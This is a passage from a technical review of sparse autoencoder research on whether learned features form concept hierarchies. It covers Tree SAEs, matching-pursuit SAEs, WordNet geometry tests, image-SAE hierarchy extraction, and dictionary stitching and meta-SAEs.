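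The reconstruction condition isn't enough by itself either. For the same probe, another latent, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly" as numerical prefixes, ranked above the time latent, even though the prefix "Mon" resembles "Monday" only in spelling. The coverage condition would exclude this latent as a parent if it doesn't fire whenever the Monday latent does.

#### How many false pairs it removes

Cao and colleagues plot error rates for the different SAE designs but give no overall number or percentage of coverage pairs that the condition removes. They do describe four individual cases:

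| Parent latent | SAE | Pairs with high coverage | Pairs with low alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent latent with no clear meaning | Tree SAE, four levels | 10 | 10 |
| Expressions of time | Tree SAE, two levels | 3 | 1 |
| Latent 1605 | Matryoshka SAE | 2 | 1 |
| Latent 451 | TopK SAE | 5 | 0 |

That makes 12 of 20 pairs, or 60%, but the researchers chose the cases to illustrate the problem, so this rate doesn't estimate how common it is. The cases show that high coverage can be misleading in more than one kind of SAE.

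The first row may exaggerate the problem for ordinary SAEs. The frequent latent fires on about 20% of tokens, so it should cover an unrelated latent about 20% of the time, not 100%. The coverage may reach 100% because the Tree SAE prevents a child from firing without its assigned parent, but Cao and colleagues don't report whether the ten latents were assigned to this parent. A Matryoshka SAE has no such rule, though, so the rule can't explain every false pair.

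For TopK SAEs, they also sampled 100 parents and ranked each one's possible children by coverage. At every sparsity level, pairs with higher coverage tended to satisfy the reconstruction condition more often. Coverage is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to which latents belong together.

#### How the tree learns its links

In a Tree SAE, each latent has either a parent at an earlier level or no parent. If latent $i$ has the value $f_i(x)$ before the tree takes effect, its final value is

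$$f_i^*(x) = \begin{cases} f_i(x) & \text{if its parent is active or it has no parent} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The loss is nested, as in a Matryoshka SAE. A latent can get a new parent during training, but only if it has not fired for more than 10 million tokens. For each possible parent, the method sums the reconstruction error on the tokens where that parent fires. It then assigns children one at a time to the parent with the most error per child.

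For example, suppose three parents have total errors of 12, 5 and 3, and there are four children to assign. The first two children go to the first parent, because 12 and then $12/2 = 6$ are larger than 5. The third goes to the second parent, because 5 is larger than $12/3 = 4$. The last goes to the first parent, because 4 is larger than both $5/2 = 2.5$ and 3. The parents end up with three, one and no children.

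This rule puts latents where error remains, without comparing meanings. A frequent parent with no clear meaning can accumulate a lot of error and receive many children, which may learn unrelated features.

Cao and colleagues argue mathematically that the nested loss discourages such pairs. They consider inputs that contain only the child's concept and let $S_p$ and $S_c$ be the similarities of the parent's and child's decoder directions to it. If the two decoder directions are almost perpendicular, the losses are approximately

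$$\text{ordinary: } 1 - S_p^2 - S_c^2 \qquad\qquad \text{nested: } 2 - 2S_p^2 - S_c^2$$

The ordinary loss is the same whether the parent or the child represents the concept. The nested loss counts the parent's similarity twice, so an unrelated parent increases the loss. But the nested loss is lowest at $S_p = 1$, where the parent has become the child's concept, which is an extreme form of hedging. A parent with several children presumably can't move all the way towards any of them, but the derivation doesn't cover this case because it includes only one child.

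#### Results and limits

The main tests used layer 5 of GPT-2 small, dictionaries of 24,576 latents and between 32 and 80 active latents. Cao and colleagues sampled 100 parents from the more frequently active half of each dictionary and measured how many of their pairs passed the reconstruction condition. Tree SAEs had substantially more valid pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs, whether the researchers took the pairs from the learned tree or found them by coverage. The tree was slightly more accurate than coverage.

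Tree SAEs were designed to satisfy this condition, so the other tests provide more independent evidence of their quality. They were about as good as Matryoshka SAEs on absorption, feature splitting and interpretability, and reconstructed activations better than Matryoshka and TopK SAEs. Their latents overlapped slightly more than those of Matryoshka SAEs. Children of the same parent fired together at an average rate below 3%, so they at least covered different cases.

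The design also leaves more latents unused than other SAEs do. In a test on a four-level tree, reassignment cut the share of latents at one level that never became active from about 8% to almost none. Cao and colleagues still list unused latents as a weakness and suggest a softer rule for when child latents may fire. They also acknowledge that some pairs in the finished trees fail the reconstruction condition.

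### Matching pursuit: encoding what remains

A hierarchy does not have to be explicit in the dictionary. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, instead changed how the SAE selects its latents. They used matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. It starts with the whole activation vector as the remainder $r$ and repeats three steps:

1. Find the latent $j$ whose direction $d_j$ has the largest match with $r$.
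2. Add the match, $d_j \cdot r$, to the latent's value.
3. Replace $r$ with $r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j$.

The earlier worked example, with input $(3.1,\ 3.9)$, shows the difference from TopK.

| Latent | Direction | Match in round 1 | Match in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 3.10 | **0.112** |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 3.90 | −0.084 |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | **4.98** | 0 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | −3.10 | −0.112 |

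The first round selects latent 3. Subtracting $4.98 \times (0.6,\ 0.8)$ leaves a remainder of $(0.112,\ -0.084)$. The second round selects latent 1, which leaves $(0,\ -0.084)$ and reduces the squared error from 0.0196 to 0.0071. With $K = 2$, the TopK SAE overshoots and has a squared error of about 15.9.

Still, matching pursuit hasn't found the exact description, which uses latents 1 and 2, because it first selected a combination of the two and never revises earlier selections.

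#### Conditional orthogonality

The method suits a particular arrangement of features, which Costa and colleagues call conditional orthogonality. If $\ell(i)$ is the level of feature $i$ in a hierarchy, a dictionary is conditionally orthogonal when

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \ell(i) \neq \ell(j)$$

Features at different levels, such as "animal" and "dog", are perpendicular, while features at the same level, such as "dog" and "cat", can have similar directions.

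After each round, the remainder is perpendicular to the latent just selected. If the animal latent is selected first, the next selection depends only on what distinguishes this animal from others. But the remainder may not stay perpendicular to latents selected earlier. In the numerical example, its match with latent 3 is 0 after round 1 but −0.067 after round 2. Costa and colleagues found that remainders were often still nearly perpendicular to earlier selections.

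The method also doesn't have to select the general latent first. Suppose a dog has the vector $2p + c$. With separate latents for $p$ and $c$, the first round removes the animal part and the second removes the dog part. But if the dictionary has a latent that points along $2p + c$, its match is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, which is larger than the animal latent's 2, so the method selects it first and nothing remains. This is absorption, because the animal latent never fires for the dog.

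#### Synthetic hierarchies

Costa and colleagues tested the method on 20 features in 20 dimensions. Eleven features were at the top level, and three of those had three children each. On average, 1.36 features were active on each input. They varied how similar the feature directions were within a level but kept directions at different levels perpendicular.

| Similarity within a level | Matching-pursuit SAE | Other SAEs |
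|---|---|---|
| 0 | Recovered the dictionary exactly | Ordinary and batch TopK SAEs showed absorption; Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it but made siblings negatively similar |
| 0.3 | Recovered the latent values exactly | Absorption continued in ordinary and batch TopK SAEs; Matryoshka results varied |
| 0.6 | Recovered some of the similarity and most of the hierarchy | Ordinary and batch TopK SAEs recovered part of the similarity |
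| 0.9 | Kept the hierarchy but lost much of the similarity | All designs did worse |

These are good results for features that fit the method's assumptions, but the training conditions differed. The other SAEs had to use an average of 1.36 latents, while matching pursuit could keep selecting latents until the remainder was very small or its selection stopped changing. Training therefore put less pressure on it to combine a parent and child into one latent.

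The strengths of the active features also varied from input to input. A single latent along $p + c$ fits a dog exactly only if the two parts are equally strong, so matching pursuit would often need further rounds to correct the error. With a separate latent for each part, it always needs just two rounds. This might be why absorption did not appear, but testing that explanation would require constant strengths and a limit on the number of rounds.

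#### Real models

Matching-pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance in the final layers of four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, than other designs with the same number of active latents. Across the whole dictionary, their directions overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs, but the latents active on any one input overlapped less.

Costa and colleagues interpret the lower overlap as conditional orthogonality. It also follows fairly directly from the algorithm, because once a direction has been subtracted, a latent with nearly the same direction has little left to match. The overlap would therefore be lower even if the model had no hierarchy.

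They also found that in models that represent images and text in the same space, most latents in ordinary SAEs responded either to images or to captions, but many in matching-pursuit SAEs responded to both. The researchers suggest that early rounds remove what is specific to images or text and leave the shared content for later rounds.

The language experiments were preliminary and used a four-layer model of children's stories. With more latents than the 100 used in training, the reconstruction error kept falling for matching pursuit but rose sharply for TopK, so users of matching pursuit can choose the number of latents after training. However, matching pursuit needs 100 rounds of comparison with the dictionary to find 100 latents, whereas TopK needs one.

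Cao and colleagues checked whether latents in a real model form parent–child pairs, which none of these experiments did, and their results are much less favourable. On GPT-2 small, matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the four designs but were significantly worse than TopK on absorption and feature splitting. Their latents were also less interpretable. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found a similar combination of good reconstruction and poorly matched features on synthetic data.

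This is what we would expect from the example with $2p + c$, since a method that always takes the best available match will favour latents that combine several features. Costa and colleagues present the design as a way to study features with a certain structure, not as a generally better SAE, and warn that it may suit other structures poorly.

### Learning a forest

In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train a series of SAEs jointly with the parent–child relationships between features in different SAEs. The result is a forest of separate trees, so the dictionary doesn't need a single root concept. Like Muchane and colleagues, they call their model a hierarchical SAE, but the two designs differ.

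Luo and colleagues report that the method recovered meaningful hierarchies in several language models and at several layers, with about the same reconstruction quality and interpretability as ordinary SAEs. They were motivated mainly by feature splitting, which they take as a sign that language has a hierarchical structure in these models. That inference is uncertain, because an SAE can split a feature even when the data have no finer structure. In that case, a link from a general latent to its split versions could describe the SAEs accurately without describing the language model.

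### What each design fixes in advance

The designs differ most in how much of the hierarchy the researcher chooses before training starts.

| Design | Fixed in advance | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-structured sparse coding | The complete tree | What each node represents |
| Hierarchical SAE (Muchane and colleagues) | Two levels, the children of each parent, at most one active child per parent | What the parents and children represent |
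| Tree SAE | The number of levels and their sizes, the rule that a child needs its parent | Which parent each latent has, how many children each parent has, what they represent |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | The selection rule and when it stops | What the latents represent; there are no links |
| Feature forest (Luo and colleagues) | The use of a series of SAEs with links between them | The links and what the latents represent |

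A staircase SAE constrains the relationships between latents even less, since a new latent has no parent among the earlier ones and can fire without any of them.

Like the levels of a Matryoshka SAE, everything in the middle column reflects the researcher's choices, not the language model. Perfect coverage between a parent and its assigned child in the hierarchical SAE and the Tree SAE isn't evidence about the language model either, because the architecture guarantees it.

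The meanings of linked latents are better evidence, but they also need a control. A child trains only on tokens where its parent is active, so it is likely to learn something related to those tokens even if its parent was chosen at random. Researchers could measure this effect by training a Tree SAE with fixed, random parents and scoring its pairs in the same way. If the learned tree scored much higher, its choice of links would be capturing more than the effect of this restriction. Cao and colleagues trained a version without reassignment, but they compared only the number of unused latents.

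## Tests of whether learned features form concept hierarchies

Links that an architecture imposes aren't evidence that a model has a hierarchy, so a fairer test examines models and SAEs without an imposed tree structure. Even then, it is easy to confuse whether the data contains a hierarchy, whether the model represents it, and whether the SAE recovers it. Every photograph of a dog is a photograph of an animal, regardless of how a model represents it. A model may represent that relation, for example by giving all animals a common component, or it may not. Even if it does, an SAE may fail to recover the relation, because absorption can keep a parent latent from activating when its feature is present.

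A hierarchy among latents could come from the data alone. Even an untrained network tends to give similar vectors to similar inputs, so an SAE trained on those vectors might find groups and subgroups. Several controls help exclude such explanations.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Shuffled or frequency-matched pairs | Two latents overlap only because one of them fires very often |
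| A model with random weights | The hierarchy comes from the data, and training the model added nothing |
| Repeated SAE training | The links are an accident of one training run |
| An outside taxonomy | The links are consistent but do not run from general to specific |

### A shared component for animals

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, tested Gemma-2B without an SAE, using the model's whitened unembedding vectors.

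They begin with what a vector for "animal" ought to do. Adding it to the model's final activation vector should make animal words more likely, but it should not favour mammals over birds, or it would be partly a mammal vector. Every animal word must therefore match it equally well, and other words should not match it at all. If $g(y)$ is the whitened vector of token $y$ and $\ell_w$ is the vector for concept $w$, then

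$$\ell_w \cdot g(y) = \begin{cases} \lVert \ell_w \rVert^2 & \text{if } y \text{ is an example of } w \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Park and colleagues prove that if such vectors exist, then for any concept $z$ that falls under $w$,

$$\ell_w \cdot (\ell_z - \ell_w) = 0$$

The parent vector is perpendicular to the difference between the child and parent vectors, not to the child vector. If the animal vector is $(2, 0)$ and the mammal vector is $(2, 1)$, the difference $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to $(2, 0)$, but the animal and mammal vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.89. The earlier example of animals and dogs assumed the same arrangement, with $p$ for an animal and $p + c$ for a dog.

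#### The WordNet test

Park and colleagues used WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific, as the outside taxonomy. They selected the 593 noun and 364 verb concepts that had at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each concept, they estimated a vector from 70% of its words and tested it on the other 30%.

The theory predicts a score of 1 for examples of the concept and 0 for everything else. The held-out nouns scored near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled which vector belonged to which word, the scores for the held-out nouns dropped to about 0. This is good evidence that the model represents the categories, because a vector learned from some animals also distinguishes animals not used to estimate it from other words. Results on LLaMA-3-8B were largely the same.

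They also calculated the effect of adding the difference between two concept vectors to the model's final activation. The table gives the average change in the log of the probability ratio between two groups of words.

| Change added | Effect on the intended words | Effect on words one level down |
|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 | −0.06 (mammal to reptile) |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 | 0.38 (crystal to food) |
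| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 | −0.15 (athlete to player) |

The averages in the last column are close to zero, as the theory requires, but the standard deviations are between 1.1 and 1.5, so individual pairs of words still shift. The effect is the same for every input text because it depends only on dot products between fixed vectors. The test therefore describes the model's output vocabulary, not how the model uses concepts while processing a sentence.

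#### How much of the geometry is chance

The perpendicular differences are harder to interpret because almost any two random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine similarity has a standard deviation of only $1/\sqrt{2048} \approx 0.02$.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this explains the result. They ran the original code on emotion words and found that joy was perpendicular to sadness, although opposites should presumably point in opposite directions. Five nonsense categories, each made of around 100 unrelated objects, produced a similar picture, and the real animal categories did too when random numbers replaced the trained unembedding vectors. The pattern in these plots therefore can't be evidence that training produced a hierarchy.

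They illustrate the reason with six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. Tokens a, b and c are "bleggs", and a is also a "lant". With the scaling that Park and colleagues use, the blegg vector is the average of the three tokens, so

$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{lant}} - \ell_{\text{blegg}}) = \tfrac{1}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3} = 0$$

Golechha and colleagues write the blegg vector as a sum, which would give −2, but their conclusion holds for the average. The categories are meaningless, and the difference is perpendicular only because every lant is a blegg.

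Park and colleagues had anticipated some of this, and one of their controls replaced each parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine similarity moved far from zero, which they took as evidence against a chance explanation, but this shift would also be expected by chance. If a child and an unrelated parent are perpendicular and equally long, the child minus the parent has a cosine similarity of $-1/\sqrt{2} \approx -0.71$ with the parent.

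In another, much more informative control, they estimated each vector from its own random 70% of the concept's words, so the words behind a child's vector were no longer a subset of those behind its parent's. If we again assume that all word vectors are perpendicular and that concept vectors are averages, the expected cosine similarity is −0.24 when the child has half as many words as its parent and −0.16 when it has a quarter as many. Shuffled vectors did give values around −0.2, but the real vectors stayed near zero.

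Real animal words therefore share a component that doesn't depend on which animals are averaged. Related concepts such as "mammal" and "bird" also had similar vectors, and this similarity disappeared after shuffling. These results hold despite the challenge. The fact that the remainder is perpendicular adds little evidence, because two unrelated directions would be nearly perpendicular anyway.

The evidence also comes only from the unembedding, the model's last step. Whitening the unembedding vectors gives no corresponding geometry for internal layers, where most of the SAEs in this report operate. Park and colleagues leave finding such a geometry as an open problem.

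### Extracting hierarchies from image SAEs

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) compared six SAE designs on images. They trained SAEs on whole-image embeddings from CLIP and DINOv2 and on image-patch activations from layer 26 of Gemma-4 E2B, a Google model that accepts text and images. They trained each design three times, with about 6,144 latents per SAE.

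Four of the designs are familiar: TopK, the Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, the matching-pursuit SAE, and the hierarchical SAE from Muchane and colleagues. The fifth, EWG-SAE, divides its latents into fixed groups with different sparsity penalties. The sixth is another Matryoshka SAE, which nests sparsity levels. It reconstructs an embedding from its 64 strongest latents, then from its 128 strongest, and so on up to the full dictionary, and sums the weighted errors.

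Only the hierarchical SAE has explicit links. For the others, the researchers adapted a procedure from *CFM*:

1. Run the SAE on 500,000 images, keeping the 64 strongest latents for each image. Discard latents that fire on fewer than 20 images.
2. Make latent $p$ a parent of latent $c$ if $p$ is active on at least 90% of the occasions when $c$ fires, counting strong firings of $c$ more heavily.
3. Remove top-level latents with fewer than five descendants, and any latent whose children make up at least 5% of the dictionary.
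4. Delete each direct link that a longer path through the graph already implies.

(For Gemma-4, they used 50,000 images with 280 patches each.) They then scored the graphs on separate images, so a link that held only by coincidence in the first set would score badly.

#### Seven measures

| Measure | What it calculates |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity | How similar the images that activate a latent are |
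| Abstractness | Share of links whose child is more monosemantic than its parent |
| Sibling similarity | How similar the images for a parent's different children are |
| Implication | How often the parent is active when the child is |
| Dominance | How often the parent is at least as strong as the child when both are active |
| Refinement | How often an active parent has at least one active child |
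| Conditional correlation | Whether the parent gets stronger as its strongest child does |

The measures don't need labels, but Grandien and colleagues checked the first three against the ImageNet hierarchy of object classes. They treated each class as a perfect latent and found that the child was more monosemantic than the parent in 94% of links. This is evidence that the measure tracks generality, but it doesn't test the SAE's links, because the researchers didn't match learned latents to ImageNet classes.

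#### Mostly shallow graphs

The graphs for CLIP varied greatly in size. These are averages over three training runs.

| Design | Latents in graph | Latents with children | Latents at level 3 or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Hierarchical SAE | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
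| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary TopK SAE showed more hierarchy than one might expect. About a third of its latents fitted into a graph, children were usually more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar. But active parents rarely had an active child, and the activation strengths of parents and children were only weakly related. EWG-SAE did no better.

Parents and children generally fired together more appropriately in both kinds of Matryoshka SAE than in TopK. With nested sizes, however, the latents were mostly abstract, and monosemanticity and abstractness were both near their random baselines. Only nested sparsity produced substantial deeper levels. One of its graphs places chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens. The graph also places angels under birds, probably because they have wings.

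Some of that depth may be duplication. About 1,700 latents, around half of the nested-sparsity graph for CLIP, overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that both fired on more than half of the images where either did. Near-copies would make siblings look similar and parents look frequently refined without adding any narrower concepts. The average overlap with the closest sibling was 0.07 at the top level and 0.49 at the next.

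The hierarchical SAE scored well where its routing guaranteed a good score, but its parent features were usually more specific than their children. In one example, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the images for one of its children had no discernible theme. The examples from Muchane and colleagues suggested a much better result, although their SAE used text and had many more parents.

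Matching pursuit produced no graph for CLIP, since its latents rarely fire together in the required way. Comparing activation patterns with a different similarity measure did produce one, but only 3% of its links had a more specific child. On Gemma-4, the standard procedure found a single parent with its children in two of the three runs.

#### Absorption that does not switch the parent off

Grandien and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to absorption. The 90% threshold excludes most cases where the parent is inactive, but a child can also weaken its parent without deactivating it. They call this soft absorption, and it resembles the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues found in toy data. For every design, the average correlation between parent and child strength was positive, but many families had a negative correlation.

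The two measures behind this conclusion can also give low scores without any absorption. If an image contains a weak general feature and a strong specific one, a faithful dictionary will have a weak parent latent and a strong child latent, so dominance will be low. Negative correlations could come from preprocessing that gives every embedding the same length, because a larger child component then leaves less room for the parent's, even in a perfect dictionary. Running the measures on synthetic data with a faithful dictionary would show how large these effects are.

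#### What the controls cover

Chance overlap is unlikely to explain most of the links. With 64 of 6,144 latents active, the average latent fires on about 1% of images, so the overlap between two unrelated latents should fall far below the 90% threshold unless the parent fires on almost every image. The third step of the procedure removes many such cases.

Firing frequency matters more for the abstractness measure. A parent that fires more often than its child usually covers more varied images, so the child can look more specific even if the concepts are unrelated. The false pairs that Cao and colleagues describe would pass for the same reason. The baseline for this measure is 50%, the value for two random latents. Random pairs with the same firing rates as the linked pairs would be a fairer comparison.

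The three training runs gave graphs of similar size and shape. For TopK on CLIP, the number of latents varied by only about 2%. The statistics are therefore stable across runs, but the links may not be, because two runs could each produce 2,100 latents and link them differently. Matching latents between runs and counting the links they share would show whether the links are stable too.

Grandien and colleagues found similar trends across the three encoders and infer that the difficulties come mainly from the SAEs, which seems reasonable. But all three were trained, and an encoder with random weights would show how much of the hierarchy was already in the images. At least one grouping clearly came from CLIP's training, because a single "pool" latent covered swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiard tables, which share a word but look nothing alike. This grouping would count as an error against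 a taxonomy of objects, even though the model learned it.

### Feature families in scientific abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for hierarchies in text embeddings, where a single vector represents a whole document. They embedded 272,000 astrophysics abstracts and 153,000 machine-learning abstracts with an OpenAI model, then trained TopK SAEs on each collection separately.

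A feature family is a frequent parent latent and several rarer child latents in the same SAE. To find families, the researchers kept only latents whose activity a language model could predict well from a written label. They weighted the link between each pair of latents by how often both fired on the same abstract, divided by one latent's frequency, and dropped links below 0.1. They kept the strongest remaining links that connect the latents without forming a loop, and pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. They then removed the parents and repeated the process to find smaller families.

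The main evidence is the ratio of how often a parent feature fires with its children to how often the children fire with each other. This ratio should be high in a tree of mutually exclusive subtopics.

| Latents in SAE | Ratio, astrophysics | Ratio, machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 11.0 | 2.4 |
| 6,144 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| 9,216 | 6.9 | 1.2 |

These ratios need a frequency-matched baseline. If the latents fired independently, the expected ratio would be the parent's frequency divided by a typical child's. A parent active on 10% of abstracts with children active on 1% would score 10 even if they were unrelated. The procedure always makes the more frequent latent the parent, so even unrelated latents tend to score above 1. The ratio of 1.2 for the largest machine-learning SAE is weak evidence of a hierarchy even without that baseline.

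O'Neill and colleagues also report that latents fire together 1.8 to 8.4 times as often within families as across them. But they built the families from the same co-firing counts, so some difference is inevitable. One could estimate its size by shuffling each latent's activity across abstracts, which keeps its frequency, and then repeating the whole procedure.

The threshold of 0.1 is also far looser than the 90% that Grandien and colleagues require. Two topics that often appear in the same paper can meet the 0.1 threshold even if neither is a special case of the other. A family is therefore better evidence that topics are related than that one is a special case of another.

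Even related topics are useful for searching a library of papers. Language-model descriptions of whole families predicted fairly well which abstracts would activate those families, with median F1 scores between 0.73 and 0.86. The researchers also changed search queries by adjusting a whole family at once. Turning a family down worked better than having a language model rewrite the query, but turning one up did not.

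O'Neill and colleagues suggest the Unified Astronomy Thesaurus, which arranges astronomical concepts in a hierarchy, as a possible standard for judging the families. It would be a good test because a family that puts one kind of star under stars in general should match the thesaurus, while a family that groups unrelated topics only because they appear in the same papers should not.

### Stitching dictionaries of different sizes

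The families come from a single dictionary, but much of the enthusiasm for hierarchies comes from comparing dictionaries. If feature splitting reflects a hierarchy in the model, as Luo and colleagues believe, the features in a wider dictionary should mostly be more specific versions of those in a narrower one.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* by moving latents between SAEs, a method they call stitching. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and used two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

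For each latent in the larger SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one. On GPT-2, they called a latent "novel" if this cosine similarity was below 0.7 and a "reconstruction" latent if it was higher. Adding a novel latent to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error, but adding a reconstruction latent usually increased it, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. To avoid this, they grouped similar latents from both SAEs and swapped whole groups. They could move gradually from 768 latents to 12,288 by adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, and both kinds of step reduced the error on average.

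One novel latent in the 1,536-latent SAE fired on the phrase "make sure". No latent in the 768-latent SAE had a similarity much above 0.3 with it. The smaller SAE's error rose from 2.70 when this latent was off to 3.29 when it was on, twice the rise in the larger SAE.

Leask and colleagues count 657 novel latents among the 1,536 in the larger dictionary, which leaves 879 that resemble something in the 768-latent dictionary. If every latent in the smaller dictionary has a counterpart among the 879, then only 111 of the 768 extra latents come from splitting, and the other 657 cover information the smaller dictionary missed. Splitting is therefore a minor part of what extra width provides for this pair, though some of the smaller dictionary's latents may have no counterpart, and the balance could differ at larger sizes.

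The count depends on the threshold, which the researchers set at 0.4 for Gemma after seeing how similarity affected the error. Still, the two kinds of latent don't seem specific to one model, since the workshop paper *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* also found both in Pythia-410M.

The reconstruction latents don't form a tree either, because some resemble several latents in the smaller dictionary. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a coloured shape. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", and use only one. The larger dictionary is sparser but contains no extra information.

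A "blue square" latent would pass as a child of both "blue" and "square", because every blue square is blue and is a square. Tests based on which latents fire together can't distinguish a combination like this from a specific concept that the model represents separately.

### Breaking latents into more general ones

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of a first. The first SAE had 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents. About four meta-latents were active for each decoder direction, and they explained 55% of the variance, which is far above chance. The best four of 2,304 random directions would explain only about 5% of a random vector of the same dimension, though a dictionary trained on random vectors would do somewhat better.

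A meta-SAE's decompositions often make sense, but they reflect what latents' directions have in common, which includes associations and spelling as well as general categories. A latent for Albert Einstein breaks into meta-latents that include scientists, famous people and German. These are more general than Einstein, so they resemble a hierarchy in which one child has several parents. The same latent also uses a meta-latent for words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system uses one for Californian cities, presumably because of Google, even though Android is not a kind of city.

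To check the meta-latents' descriptions, the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to use them to pick the right latent out of five. It picked correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. The four wrong options were random latents, so a rough match of topic would often have been enough. The test would be stricter if the wrong options came from the same topic, such as other physicists for Einstein.

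The meta-latents also closely resembled latents from ordinary SAEs of similar size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the nearest one from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction got only slightly worse. This is the best evidence that latents in a large dictionary are partly combinations of latents in a small one. Some of the fit could still come from clustering. If 20 latents are near-copies of one another, a single meta-latent can explain most of each one without being combined with others.

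### Whether there is one correct set of features

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that the features don't break down further. Stitching shows that the smaller dictionaries are incomplete, and the meta-SAE suggests that the larger one isn't atomic. Widening a dictionary therefore makes it more complete but less atomic, so no width they tested gives a canonical set. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

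The experiments do not directly test uniqueness, which would require comparing several training runs at the same width. They also do not show whether the model has a canonical set of features that SAEs fail to find. The sparsity penalty favours latents that combine features even when the underlying features are independent, so an SAE trained on a model with exactly six colour and shape features could still learn the nine-latent dictionary. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical features exist. Their study covers only two language models and no very large SAEs.

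This makes it hard to treat splitting as direct evidence of a hierarchy. The meta-SAE was applied only to decoder weights, so a more direct experiment would replace the Einstein latent's contribution to the model's activations with the sum of its meta-latents. If the model's predictions barely changed, the meta-latents would account for what the model uses from the Einstein latent, whereas a large change would mean that the part the meta-SAE leaves out contains something specific to Einstein.
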